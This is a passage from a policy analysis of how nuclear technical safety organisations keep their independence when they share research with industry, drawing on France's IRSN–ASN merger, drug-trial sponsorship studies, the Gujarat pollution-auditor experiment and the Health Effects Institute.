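The last condition protects the regulator from its adviser as well as from industry. In the arrangements the IAEA document describes, a framework agreement sets out the roles of the regulator and an external TSO, and separate task orders specify each piece of work. The TSO's report should give the applicant's position, the TSO's own position and its conclusions, so that the regulator can see exactly where the TSO disagreed with the applicant. A joint research report cannot replace this report, because participants usually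 write joint reports to describe what they agree on.

The NEA's *Regulator and Industry Co-operation on Nuclear Safety Research* (2003) deals directly with shared research. It advises research managers in industry, regulators and research centres on how to collaborate and overcome the difficulties. It treats preserving the regulator's independence and demonstrating that independence to the public as two tasks. The distinction is useful because none of the six conditions requires a TSO to prove anything to outsiders. A TSO could keep its teams separate and still have nothing to show a sceptical resident near a plant, unless it had published who paid for the research, who worked on it and who reviewed the application.

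### Applying the conditions to a fuel test

Suppose a TSO, a power company and a fuel manufacturer jointly pay a laboratory to heat samples of heavily used cladding until they burst. Two years later, the power company applies to keep its fuel in the reactor for longer and cites the results. SCIP, the Swedish cladding project, has a similar mix of participants.

Before signing the research contract, the TSO should tell the regulator about it, including who is paying, who will supply the samples and whether anyone expects an application to follow. It makes sense to do this for jointly funded projects as well as for services to a licensee, because the difference between them almost disappears when the TSO's own laboratory runs the test and receives the company's money.

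The TSO should also work out whether it could afford to leave the project. If the company's contribution pays the salaries of the TSO's fuel specialists, their jobs will depend on the company when they review its application. It would be sounder for the TSO to pay its reviewers, and perhaps pay for a few additional tests, with money the company doesn't control.

The partners can then design the experiment together. The company knows how hot its fuel gets and how long it stays in the reactor, and the manufacturer knows how it made the cladding. But the TSO should keep a list of the tests it wanted that the other partners rejected. If the project leaves out the hottest conditions to save money, for example, the reviewers need to know this when the company later claims that the tests cover every likely accident.

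Everyone should receive the measurements at the same time. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), also carries out shared research. It offers contributing partners a chance to help shape the work and "exclusive early sight of the results", so that they can deal with emerging hazards in their businesses. Those terms may be reasonable when many employers face the hazard being studied, since workers benefit if firms act early. But in a licensing case, early access would give the applicant time to build its argument around the data before any outsider could examine them.

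After the tests, the partners can discuss what happened in the furnace, including when each tube burst and whether an instrument failed. They should not discuss how much safety margin a real plant needs, because that is a safety assessment, and the TSO would find it hard to reject a margin it had helped the applicant calculate.

The company then writes its application without the TSO's help, and the regulator asks the TSO to review it. The ETSON rule excludes TSO staff who participated in the work under assessment, but "the work" could mean only the application or also the experiment behind it. Excluding staff who worked on the experiment would remove the people who best know its weaknesses, but including them would let its designer judge whether it was good enough. A reasonable compromise is to let the designer explain how the experiment worked and answer questions, while someone else decides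 whether it supports the application.

The review should start from the plant's design and the test records. If the TSO has to use the same computer code as the company, it should build its own model of the fuel rather than rerun the company's file. Another person should then check the results, as the assessment process in TECDOC-1835 requires. The regulator receives the TSO's advice and decides whether to approve the application, set a lower limit, ask for more tests or refuse.

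This procedure would satisfy all six conditions, provided the TSO's funding was secure. The TSO and the company would have different people and calculations and no say in each other's conclusions, but they would still use the same bursting temperatures.

### Why separate teams can repeat the same error

Suppose the furnace's temperature sensors read 30°C too high, so the laboratory records that the cladding bursts at 830°C when it actually bursts at 800°C. The company calculates that its fuel would reach 790°C in an accident and reports a margin of 40°C. The TSO's separate calculation gives 795°C, for a margin of 35°C. If the regulator requires at least 25°C, both calculations support approval, even though the true margins are only 10°C and 5°C.

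Nobody has behaved badly in this invented case. The two teams independently checked the peak temperature of the fuel, but neither checked the temperature at which the fuel bursts. The small difference between their calculations still looks reassuring, because it suggests that two independent teams have reached roughly the same answer.

A shared error can reduce the protection that a second review provides. Suppose each of two reviews misses a particular fault 10% of the time. If they are completely independent, the probability that both miss it is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

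Now suppose that 30% of the misses have a common cause, such as faulty shared data, that affects both reviews together. The common cause makes both fail with a probability of 0.3 × 0.1, or 3%. Each review also has a separate 7% chance of missing the fault for its own reasons, and the probability that both do so is 0.07 × 0.07, or 0.49%. Adding the two gives:

0.3 × 0.1 + (0.7 × 0.1)² = 0.0349, or about 3.5%.

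The fault now gets through about three and a half times as often, although each review is as good as before. Engineers make the same kind of calculation for backup pumps that a single flood could disable together. The inputs here are illustrative, but varying them shows what would help most:

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both of two reviews miss the fault | All of three reviews miss the fault |
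|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

If the reviews are independent, adding a third team reduces the risk by a factor of ten. If 30% of misses have a common cause, a third team only reduces the risk from 3.5% to 3.0%, because it relies on the same faulty data. Cutting the share of misses with a common cause to 10% reduces the risk much more, even with only two teams. A regulator worried about shared research should therefore pay for checks on the data before it pays for another team to review the same report.

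Some checks are fairly cheap. The TSO can obtain the raw sensor readings and calibration records as well as the final table of bursting temperatures. It can heat a metal with a known melting point in the same furnace to check the sensors' accuracy. It can also send a few samples to a second laboratory, or compare the results with older experiments at other facilities. Good archives make that comparison easier. Participants in a week of talks on joint projects praised the NEA for preserving and distributing data through its Data Bank (NEA, 2024).

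Someone outside the project can also look for the error. TECDOC-1835 calls for assessing whether a TSO's research methods and results are adequate, and suggests that the TSO consult an advisory committee on the research programme. The committee would be most useful if some of its members had no part in the shared project and could ask to see the original records.

A TSO may still do better with shared data. Whether sharing makes a plant safer depends on how much it improves the evidence as well as on how much independence the reviewers lose. Without the joint project, the TSO might have only a few old measurements, and each review would be less reliable. If that raised each team's chance of missing the fault from 10% to 20%, two completely independent reviews would both miss it 4% of the time, slightly worse than the 3.5% with shared data. In this example, the two approaches are equally safe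 when each independent team has about a 19% chance of missing the fault.

### Countries with too few experts

The six conditions are hardest to meet where the same few specialists may have to serve both sides, as in Finland. TECDOC-1835 calls this a significant challenge for countries that are starting a nuclear programme or have only limited uses of radiation.

In 2015 the Lithuanian Energy Institute, one of the smaller TSOs in the IAEA's survey, had 50 permanent staff for TSO work and a budget of €6 million. The same document lists 16 areas that a TSO's safety reviews may cover, from reactor physics to fire safety and software. If those 50 people were spread evenly, each area would have about three specialists. If one of the three advises a power company and another works on a shared experiment, only one remains to review the application, and nobody from the same field is free to check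 that person's work.

Slovenia is in a similar position. It has one nuclear power plant, at Krško, and much of its nuclear expertise is at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Ljubljana. The institute is involved in international work on TSOs and reported on the fourteenth meeting of the steering committee for the IAEA's TSO group (Jožef Stefan Institute, 2019). It also operates a small research reactor, so it is both a source of expertise on nuclear safety and an operator that the Slovenian regulator oversees.

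For an application from Krško, the institute could in principle assign specialists who had not worked for the plant or on experiments with it. For a case about the institute's own research reactor, the regulator would need an assessor from another organisation, because the institute as a whole would have an interest in the outcome.

Paragraph 4.21 of the IAEA requirements seems well suited to a country like Slovenia, since it allows a regulator to use a conflicted adviser if the regulator monitors and checks the advice. But a small country's regulator recruits from the same small group of graduates and experienced engineers as the institute that advises it, so the people who check the institute's advice may have trained there. That doesn't make them biased, but the regulator should still have some of the most important calculations repeated abroad.

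Foreign TSOs already do a lot of this work. According to the IAEA document, South Korea's TSO has sent staff to the regulator in the United Arab Emirates, trained its inspectors and taken some part in licensing. Russia's TSO has helped regulators in Belarus, Turkey and Bangladesh. The receiving countries could not have built up this expertise quickly, and the visiting experts know the reactor designs well.

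They also have a weakness, because in each case the reactors come from the TSO's own country. South Korean companies built the Emirati plant, and Russia's state nuclear company supplied the reactors in the other three countries. A TSO is not the manufacturer and may have spent years criticising the design at home, but a harsh judgement abroad could still harm an important national export. A regulator can reduce the risk of bias by asking a TSO from a third country to review the most disputed questions, although those experts may need more time to understand the plant.

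At its 2018 conference in Brussels, the IAEA also promoted a method based on TECDOC-1835 that countries can use to assess their own arrangements, especially those new to nuclear power. Self-assessment can reveal, for instance, that a country has nobody who can review a fire analysis. It is less reliable for finding conflicts of interest, because the people answering may have the conflict themselves. International peer review, which TECDOC-1835 recommends for TSOs, is a better check for such conflicts.

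Hiring a foreign TSO does not automatically remove a shared error either. If the Slovenian regulator asked one to review a fuel application, and that TSO had belonged to the same joint project as the applicant, the regulator would gain a separate team but no new measurements. Before signing the contract, the regulator would need to ask which experiments the TSO's computer models depend on.

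## What did France change when it merged its technical body with its regulator?

Unlike Slovenia or Lithuania, France had plenty of nuclear experts. Its technical body, the Institute for Radiological Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN), had about 1,600 staff and spent more on research than the German or South Korean TSO spent in total. At the start of 2025, France merged it with the regulator it advised. The merger affected the experts' independence from both the nuclear industry and the officials who decide cases. The French debate was mostly about independence from the officials, but independence from industry matters more for shared research.

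### IRSN and ASN before the merger

The regulator, the Nuclear Safety Authority (ASN), had 450 to 500 officials. The technical body, IRSN, was founded in 2002 and did research and gave ASN expert advice. If EDF, the company that runs France's nuclear power stations, wanted to change how it operated a reactor, it applied to ASN. ASN put questions to IRSN, IRSN examined EDF's case and wrote an opinion, and ASN decided. IRSN wrote 200 to 300 such opinions a year, according to *Présentation du projet de règlement intérieur de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire* (2025), the record of a hearing held by OPECST, the French parliament's technology assessment office. Olivier Dubois, who had worked at IRSN for about ten years, told the hearing that the two bodies had always drawn up the questions together.

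IRSN published its opinions before ASN decided. Révolution Énergétique's *ASNR* (2025) explains that this drew public attention to the experts' findings, which obliged ASN to give them more weight. ASN could still reject IRSN's advice, but the public could see when it did.

IRSN spent about €115 million of its 2015 budget on research. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *L'ASNR débute sur fond de divergences* (2025) puts nuclear operators' payments to the institute at €60 million. Much of this was probably compulsory, since IRSN also received earmarked taxes, according to the OPECST hearing. If so, EDF could not have withheld the money after an unwelcome opinion, just as a Finnish licensee cannot refuse to pay its research levy. The €60 million should not be read as EDF's share of joint experiments, which partners settle by contract.

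IRSN and industry both took part in several of those experiments, including the Cabri fuel project and the HERA tests in FIDES-II. EDF's fees for two terms of FIDES-II were almost four times IRSN's.

Besides publishing its opinions, IRSN had two main safeguards against industry influence. The first was an ethics charter, adopted in 2013. Independence is one of the main headings in the revised version, IRSN's *Charte d’éthique et de déontologie* (2023). The second was an ethics commission of seven outsiders, who declared their own interests. IRSN reported that in 2020 and 2021 the commission advised on practical matters, including a guide to analysing ties of interest and changes to the contracts under which IRSN studied radioactivity in the environment for industrial operators. In June 2021 the commission also gave an opinion on staff who leave for private companies, but IRSN delayed publishing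 it because the rules were about to change (IRSN, 2023).

The old arrangement also protected independence in a way that did not rely on a charter. ASN received none of the money that companies contributed to IRSN's experiments, so it could judge IRSN's advice without any stake in those partnerships.

### The arguments over the merger

The government first proposed the merger in early 2023 as an addition to a bill to speed up nuclear construction, to general surprise. It dropped the idea amid political tension, but OPECST revived it in a report that July. Parliament held its final vote on 9 April 2024, and the law, *Loi n° 2024-450 du 21/05/24* (Journal officiel, 2024), is dated 21 May. The new Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection Authority, ASNR, began work on 1 January 2025.

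The government's main argument for the merger was workload. France planned six large new reactors and was considering eight more, while companies were designing small reactors and EDF wanted to run its existing reactors for longer. Supporters told a committee of the Assemblée nationale that safety cases would grow in number and complexity. The minister Roland Lescure argued that a single body would let specialists concentrate on the most important safety questions.

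The merger also had a scientific rationale. In *Une mobilisation sans précédent pour être prêts au 1er janvier 2025*, the new authority's director general, Gupta (2025), wrote that research would feed into the expert work behind every decision. OPECST's 2023 report, published by the Assemblée nationale, had proposed increasing resources, preserving independent expertise and strengthening research alongside its organisational changes.

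Hardly anyone disputed that the workload would grow, but this doesn't show that having two bodies caused delays. Stéphanie Guénot Bresson, one of ASNR's commissioners, told the OPECST hearing that licensees, experts and officials had already held joint meetings on complex cases. If they were already working together so closely, a merger had less coordination to add. These meetings also weaken the opponents' case somewhat, since the old separation was less strict than it looked on the organisation chart.

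Staff unions led the opposition. CGT's *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l’IRSN* lists the experts' independence from nuclear operators and their separation from decision-makers as different principles. François Jeffroy of the CFDT union objected to a draft of ASNR's rules that described requests for expert advice as "orders". He wanted experts to help define the questions, take responsibility for their own assessments and be able to start assessments themselves. Staff also feared that reviews of new reactors would crowd out research.

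Another critic was ANCCLI, the association of local committees that inform people living near nuclear sites. ANCCLI (2024) asked for a commission outside ASNR to check that the authority's internal rules kept expert work and decisions open to the public. It perhaps had the least to gain from either outcome, since the unions were defending their members' institute and the government wanted its reactors built. Parliament did not create the commission, but the law required ASNR to present its draft rules to OPECST before adopting them.

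### Experts and decision-makers in the same authority

Parliament also strengthened the separation inside ASNR. The government's bill would have applied it to about 30 cases a year, but legislators extended it to all cases that involve an expert assessment, about 300 a year, according to Franceinfo's *Sûreté nucléaire*. *Amendement n° CD185*, by Armand, Albertini and Roseren, would have restored the original wording, which left the details to ASNR, but they withdrew it before debate.

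ASNR adopted its internal rules on 21 January 2025 in *Décision n° 2025-DC-005 de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection*. For each case, one team prepares the decision and may ask another for an expert opinion. Nobody may belong to both teams. The manager who approves the opinion must not be someone who worked on the decision, supervised it, or is likely to make it. The teams still talk regularly and tell each other about their contacts with the licensee.

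The rules separate people by case rather than by department, so an engineer could assess one EDF application as an expert and prepare the decision on another. At the OPECST hearing, the opposition deputy Maxime Laisney doubted that people could keep switching between the two cultures, and asked why ASNR did not have separate units with separate chains of command. ASNR's president, Pierre-Marie Abadie, replied that he did not want such a strict separation, and that some groups, such as the specialists in human and organisational factors, were too small to divide.

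This is a reasonable answer for small groups, but it doesn't explain why the larger ones can't be separated. An expert who contradicts a manager in one case may need that manager's support in the next. IRSN's experts had a different employer from the officials they advised, so they were less likely to face this problem.

The final rules give experts some of what Jeffroy asked for. Experts help to frame the questions, can ask for an assessment that nobody else has requested, and can start one after discussing it with the other managers concerned. Senator Daniel Salmon worried that this discussion might stifle awkward questions. Dubois, by then a commissioner, answered that the experts could go ahead even if the managers still disagreed with them.

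Staff representatives of former IRSN employees on private contracts approved of the changes to the first draft but still gave an unfavourable opinion, because they believed they could rule only on the original text. Representatives of public officials gave no opinion, because ASNR had refused to guarantee that officials would keep their share of the workforce.

The experts' biggest loss was in the timing of publication. ASNR now publishes an expert opinion at the same time as the decision it supports, unless the commissioners choose to release it earlier. This makes it harder for outsiders to use the experts' findings to influence the decision. ASNR must publish the opinions, subject to legal secrecy, but the law does not explicitly require it to publish the longer technical reports behind them. Dubois said that ASNR would publish those reports in cases of major interest, as IRSN had done.

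In October 2026 ASNR issued a draft opinion on running EDF's reactors for more than 60 years. It found no obstacle that EDF lacked the means to address, although EDF still had considerable technical work to do. La Gazette France's *Nucléaire* reports that the public can comment until 2 December, after which ASNR will give its final opinion. Under the default rule, the expert opinions behind the draft would be published only with the final opinion. Unless ASNR releases them sooner, people will have to comment without knowing whether the experts were more cautious than the draft.

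### Research contracts with firms that need licences

The merger created a different problem in relations with industry. IRSN could share an experiment with EDF but could not grant it a licence, whereas ASNR can do both. ASNR might be reluctant to offend EDF if EDF is contributing to an experiment. A company may also find it hard to refuse a research request from the body that decides whether its reactors can run.

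The problem extends beyond EDF to CEA, which runs tests for FIDES-II and also operates nuclear facilities that ASNR regulates. ASNR may therefore depend on CEA for experiments while pressing it to dismantle old facilities faster.

The law requires ASNR's conflict-of-interest rules to cover research as well as expert assessment. It also lets the authority charge for certain services, including the use of its research equipment. The internal rules contain these main safeguards:

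| Who | Requirement |
|---|---|
| A manager with delegated power to sign research or service contracts | Takes no part in reviewing, assessing or inspecting the firms whose contracts they have signed |
| Staff who review, assess or inspect | May not advise on the fees for ASNR's paid services |
| Managers of research and expert units | Decide how to allocate cases and divide teams so as to prevent conflicts |
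| Units that do research or paid services | Send an annual summary to the commissioners and the ethics commission |
| A commissioner who has worked for a regulated firm in the past three years | Takes no part in cases concerning that firm |

Abadie told OPECST that a third party would sign the contracts to protect researchers and experts from conflicts of interest. This would be the scientific director or, until ASNR had appointed one, a director general. Assessors would then not have to negotiate with a company shortly before judging its application.

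But signing the contract is a small part of shared research. If EDF helps pay for a fuel test and later cites the results in an application, the official who signed the contract cannot work on EDF's case. The rules do not expressly exclude the scientist who designed the test, and the unit's manager decides who does the work. A careful manager would choose someone else, as the nuclear conditions for sharing research require. However, a group as small as the human-factors specialists may have nobody else to assign.

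The signing rule also does not address the authority's own interest in the contract. If a laboratory needs EDF's contribution to keep its equipment running, ASNR has an interest in that contribution whoever signs. The president delegates the power to sign contracts and also chairs the commissioners who decide the most important cases, so both lines of responsibility lead to him.

Before the merger, an external TSO could warn the regulator about a contract in advance. Now that the regulator is itself a party to the contract, the warning needs to go to someone outside it. The ethics commission receives the annual summaries, as do the commissioners, but only at the end of the year. The rules do not require ASNR to publish them. The commission has five or seven members, whom ASNR's president appoints for three years and cannot dismiss without their consent. It can investigate a question on its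 own initiative and must publish an annual report. Publishing a list of contracts, with partners and amounts, would let people outside ASNR check for themselves.

In other ways the merger has reduced the experts' ties to industry. ASNR did not inherit the €60 million that operators had paid to IRSN. The law also moved a large service for measuring workers' radiation doses to CEA. According to the Assemblée nationale, this took about 1.5 million dosimeters out of the new authority's business. The restrictions on contract signatories are in binding rules that ASNR had to present to parliament.

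Abadie's former job was an early test of the rules on personal ties. He ran the national radioactive waste agency until November 2024, and ASNR is now reviewing the agency's planned underground repository. He has withdrawn from all cases that directly concern the agency, which leaves four commissioners to decide them. If they split evenly, they must postpone the decision.

Replacing operators' payments with public money protects ASNR from industry only if the public money is reliable. In May 2026 Abadie warned OPECST that ASNR's budget for operations and investment would fall by about a quarter over three years, or some €30 million out of €135 million. Salaries are hard to cut, so he expected the savings to come from research, including the replacement of irradiators, the machines that expose materials to radiation. If ASNR can no longer pay for an experiment, it will find it harder to refuse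 an offer from EDF to share the cost, though the head of any public body has reason to describe a cut as a threat to its independence.

According to Public Sénat's *Sûreté nucléaire*, that hearing dealt mainly with the budget and the unfinished reorganisation rather than with ASNR's contracts with licensees. The scientific council, which evaluates the authority's research programmes, was due to start only in June 2026, almost a year and a half after the merger. Its eleven members come from outside ASNR and include Federico Rocchi, president of the European TSO network ETSON, as insalutenews.it's *Nucleare, ENEA entra nel Consiglio scientifico dell’Autorità francese ASNR* reported. ASNR expected staff representatives to give their opinion in autumn 2026 on the reorganisation of its technical departments, and Abadie is due back before OPECST in early 2027. By then ASNR's units should have produced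 two sets of annual summaries, which OPECST could ask to see.

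## Does industry money change what researchers and assessors find?

ASNR's budget is falling, which could make EDF's contributions to experiments harder to refuse. How much this matters depends on whether a company's money tends to change what researchers and assessors find. Nuclear research offers little evidence on this, because its experiments are few and expensive, and hardly anyone repeats one with a different funder. Medicine and pollution control offer better evidence. Drug companies and public bodies have paid for thousands of comparable trials, and in India economists changed how factories got their pollution auditors and measured the effect.

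### Drug trials and their sponsors

The broadest evidence comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research. The review combined 75 papers, each comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

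| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored compared with other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of 100 other studies favoured the product, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would. For favourable conclusions, the figure would be 67. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. The estimate for harms is too uncertain to use. The last row of the table suggests that some sponsored researchers described their results more generously than the data justified.

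There is little sign that companies get favourable results by running worse trials. Reviewers normally judge a trial with a checklist. They ask whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, whether doctors could foresee the next assignment, how many patients dropped out, and whether the researchers reported all the outcomes they measured. Cochrane's reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies on any of these points. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is receiving which treatment.

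Such checklists test how well a trial answers its question, but not whether the question was fair. A company can compare its new painkiller with a placebo when doctors want to know whether it is better than the existing drug, or it can give patients the existing drug at too low a dose. It can also run a non-inferiority trial, which only has to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one. In an analysis of trials that compared drugs directly, described by EURETINA, a European society of retina specialists, 55 of the 57 industry-funded trials designed to show non-inferiority or equivalence had favourable results. All 57 could still have done well on the usual checklist. Medical Xpress (2017) reported that Lisa Bero, one of the Cochrane reviewers, called for tools that take the source of funding into account.

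Some of this pattern may also have an innocent explanation, because companies may pay mainly for trials of drugs that they have good reason to think will work. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoided this problem by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. It did better in only one of three trials with other funding.

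Oostrom found that, across 509 published trials, a drug appeared 49% more effective relative to the other treatments in its trial when its manufacturer was a sponsor. The study counted a manufacturer as a sponsor even if an author merely had ties to it, but leaving out declared conflicts of interest reduced the effect only slightly. Nearly all of the effect came from antidepressants, because there were too few trials of antipsychotics to give a clear answer. The effect was larger (83%) among industry-funded trials alone, where a change of sponsor often meant that a rival company was paying.

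Companies tended to choose more effective drugs and weaker competitors, but this comparison holds the drugs constant, so something else must explain the remaining difference. Doses, trial length and the kinds of patients enrolled explained little of it. The main cause was that trials were more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug did well. Most of the difference disappeared when Oostrom added unpublished trials.

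This is compatible with the Cochrane finding that sponsored studies were no more selective in reporting their outcomes, because a reviewer who checks a published trial for missing outcomes can't tell that another trial was never published. Pre-registration, in which researchers put a trial on a public list before it starts, makes missing trials visible. Leading medical journals began to require it in 2005, and the sponsorship effect was smaller afterwards. Other rules and habits changed during the same period, so pre-registration may not explain the whole reduction.

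Shared research has some protection against this kind of bias. When a regulator and a power company pay for a fuel test together, both receive the measurements, so the company can't hide a bad result from the regulator. It may still be able to delay the result's release to everyone else.

Evidence on mixed funding in medicine is less direct. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry sponsors. Results favoured the sponsor in about 92% of the trials that industry funded alone and 80% of those it funded with others. The difference could mean that partners restrain a company, or that companies fund trials alone when they are most confident of success.

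Sponsorship may also affect people who only assess existing evidence, which is closer to what a TSO does when it reviews an application. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* compares published reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews that received money from the sweetener industry reached favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without industry money. Four reviews are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the funding was not assigned at random. Much stronger evidence on paid assessment comes from Gujarat, in western India.

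### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and water, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution control board. To keep auditors honest, the rules barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the board could withdraw the certificate of any auditor who filed a false report. But factories chose and paid their auditors, and the board rarely checked the work.

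Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board's cooperation. Their experiment ran for two years and included 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. They randomly chose 233 for the new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one. For the 233 factories, they made four changes:

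1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat measurements earned more than the others.

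The old arrangement worked badly. Factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

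Under the new arrangement, this fell to about 5%, a reduction of roughly 80%. The same audit firms often worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported violations more often at the factories where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. Particle readings still clustered below the limit more than the repeat measurements did, which shows that some false reporting continued.

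Factories also reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the new arrangement, which is a moderate reduction. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group raised the estimate. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they gave reasons to think those readings were genuine.

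The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the factories that cleaned up were the worst polluters. The board seldom closed a factory or cut off its power for a small violation, but it often did so when pollution was more than ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore changed factories' behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

#### Why the parts of the package are hard to separate

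Every factory in the new system got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and repeat measurements. The experiment shows that the package worked but not how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each part in a separate group. They also thought some parts would not work alone. If a central fund paid the fee but factories still chose the auditor, lenient auditors would get more work. If the fee rose without any checks, auditors could keep the extra money and still invent the readings.

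Bonuses for accuracy began only in the second year, which provides some evidence of their effect. When they began, reported pollution in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the other factories. This suggests that the bonuses helped, but something else could have changed at the same time. There were also tentative signs that auditors reported more accurately at factories under the old system soon after someone had repeated their measurements.

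The study therefore can't show that changing who pays would be enough on its own, or how the package would work over decades. The researchers noted that the people doing the repeat measurements might eventually collude with the auditors. The money came from funds raised for the study, so a permanent scheme would need another source, such as a compulsory charge on factories. The total cost was about $1,300 per factory, and the researchers tentatively estimated benefits of $7,300, based mostly on uncertain assumptions about the harm pollution does.

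### The Health Effects Institute

Since 1980, vehicle makers have helped pay for research on whether exhaust fumes harm people, even though the findings can lead to stricter and more expensive limits. They pay through the Health Effects Institute (HEI), an American non-profit that they fund jointly with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). HEI was set up after talks in 1978 and 1979 between the head of the EPA and industry chief executives, who wanted research that both sides could trust.

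The Health Effects Institute (HEI) accepts industry money but keeps its sponsors out of decisions about individual studies. According to its slides, the head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors must agree to the members of its board. The board then appoints two committees without needing the sponsors' approval. The research committee chooses studies by competition and oversees them. The review committee, which has no part in that work, examines the results when the studies are finished. HEI publishes every result, favourable or not, with the review committee's commentary.

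This deals with several of the problems in drug research. A sponsor can't pick a weak comparator or stop publication, and the people who judge a study did not run it. Companies also have less power than in the nuclear projects where paying members vote on the experiments. But sponsors still have some influence over the questions. According to MDWiki's *Health Effects Institute*, they can comment on HEI's five-year research plan. They also have a say over the board that appoints the committees. A company could therefore try to steer HEI towards less threatening subjects, although the EPA would have reason to object.

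#### The reanalysis of two air pollution studies

The best-known test of HEI's approach concerned two studies of air pollution and death. The Harvard Six Cities study, published in 1993, followed about 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years. After allowing for smoking and other differences, its researchers found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. In 1995, researchers using American Cancer Society data on about half a million adults found a 17% difference in death rates between the most and least polluted areas.

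Both studies were important to the EPA's 1997 limits on fine particles. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the underlying data, but the Harvard researchers had promised their participants confidentiality. To help resolve the dispute, HEI appointed an expert panel, which chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa to examine both sets of data. A separate panel reviewed the team's work.

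Krewski's team checked samples of the original questionnaires and death certificates, then repeated the main calculations. It got differences of 28% for the Six Cities study and 18% for the Cancer Society study, almost the same as the original figures. The team also tried other statistical methods and added factors that the original researchers had left out. These analyses, which HEI published in 2000, broadly supported the link between fine particles and death but showed that it was more complicated. For example, the link was stronger among people with less education, and in the Cancer Society data it weakened when the team allowed for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant.

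Vehicle makers would probably have preferred a different answer, so the case is good evidence that industry can help to fund a body whose results it dislikes. It is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial, because nobody knows what the same team would have found with other funding. The EPA also had an interest in the outcome, since it had already relied on the two studies. The result is more convincing because neither the EPA nor the companies selected the team.

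The reanalysis also differed from most shared research because the original researchers had already chosen the question and collected the data. HEI's sponsors had no chance to block the studies, though Krewski's team could find mistakes in them.

#### Funding and criticism

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) gets half of its core funding from the EPA and half from 28 companies that make or sell vehicles or engines, according to an undated EPA description. HEI's *Energy Research Program* (2025) still described joint government and industry funding in August 2025. HEI has also extended its approach to research on energy production through an affiliate, HEI Energy, which has separate committees for choosing studies and reviewing the final reports.

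Outsiders have questioned HEI's credibility since its early years. *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a report Congress requested from GAO, the government's audit office, examined whether HEI's organisation and internal controls were adequate, whether its research was credible and whether it had reduced disputes between the EPA and industry.

Two sponsors balance each other only while they want different things and both keep paying. If a government wanted weaker pollution limits, the EPA and the vehicle makers could both prefer less research into the harm pollution causes. If either sponsor withdrew, HEI would lose about half of its core funding and depend much more on the other. HEI's rules protect each study from its sponsors, but they don't guarantee funding for later studies.

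### What carries over to a field with few experts

Publishing all results carries over most easily because it needs hardly any extra specialists. A safety body and its industry partners can announce each experiment before it starts, describe the tests they plan and commit to a publication date. If they later drop a test, outsiders will know to ask about it, but will still have no say in which tests the partners choose.

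HEI's separate committees are harder to copy. HEI can draw on air pollution researchers and statisticians at many universities, whereas a small country may need all its nuclear fuel specialists to choose and run the experiments, leaving none to review them. People from related fields could do some of the reviewing, since checking records and repeating calculations doesn't always take a specialist. But they are less likely to notice that an experiment left out the most dangerous conditions.

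Central payment could work with only one assessor, but it would have to cover more than the assessment fee. Suppose a government pays an institute €100,000 to assess a power company's application, while the company pays the institute €2 million a year for research. The institute's fee no longer depends on pleasing the company, but its research income still does. The Gujarat experiment changed how auditors were paid for audits, but it did not test what happens when an assessor also earns other income from the firm, which is most likely in small fields.

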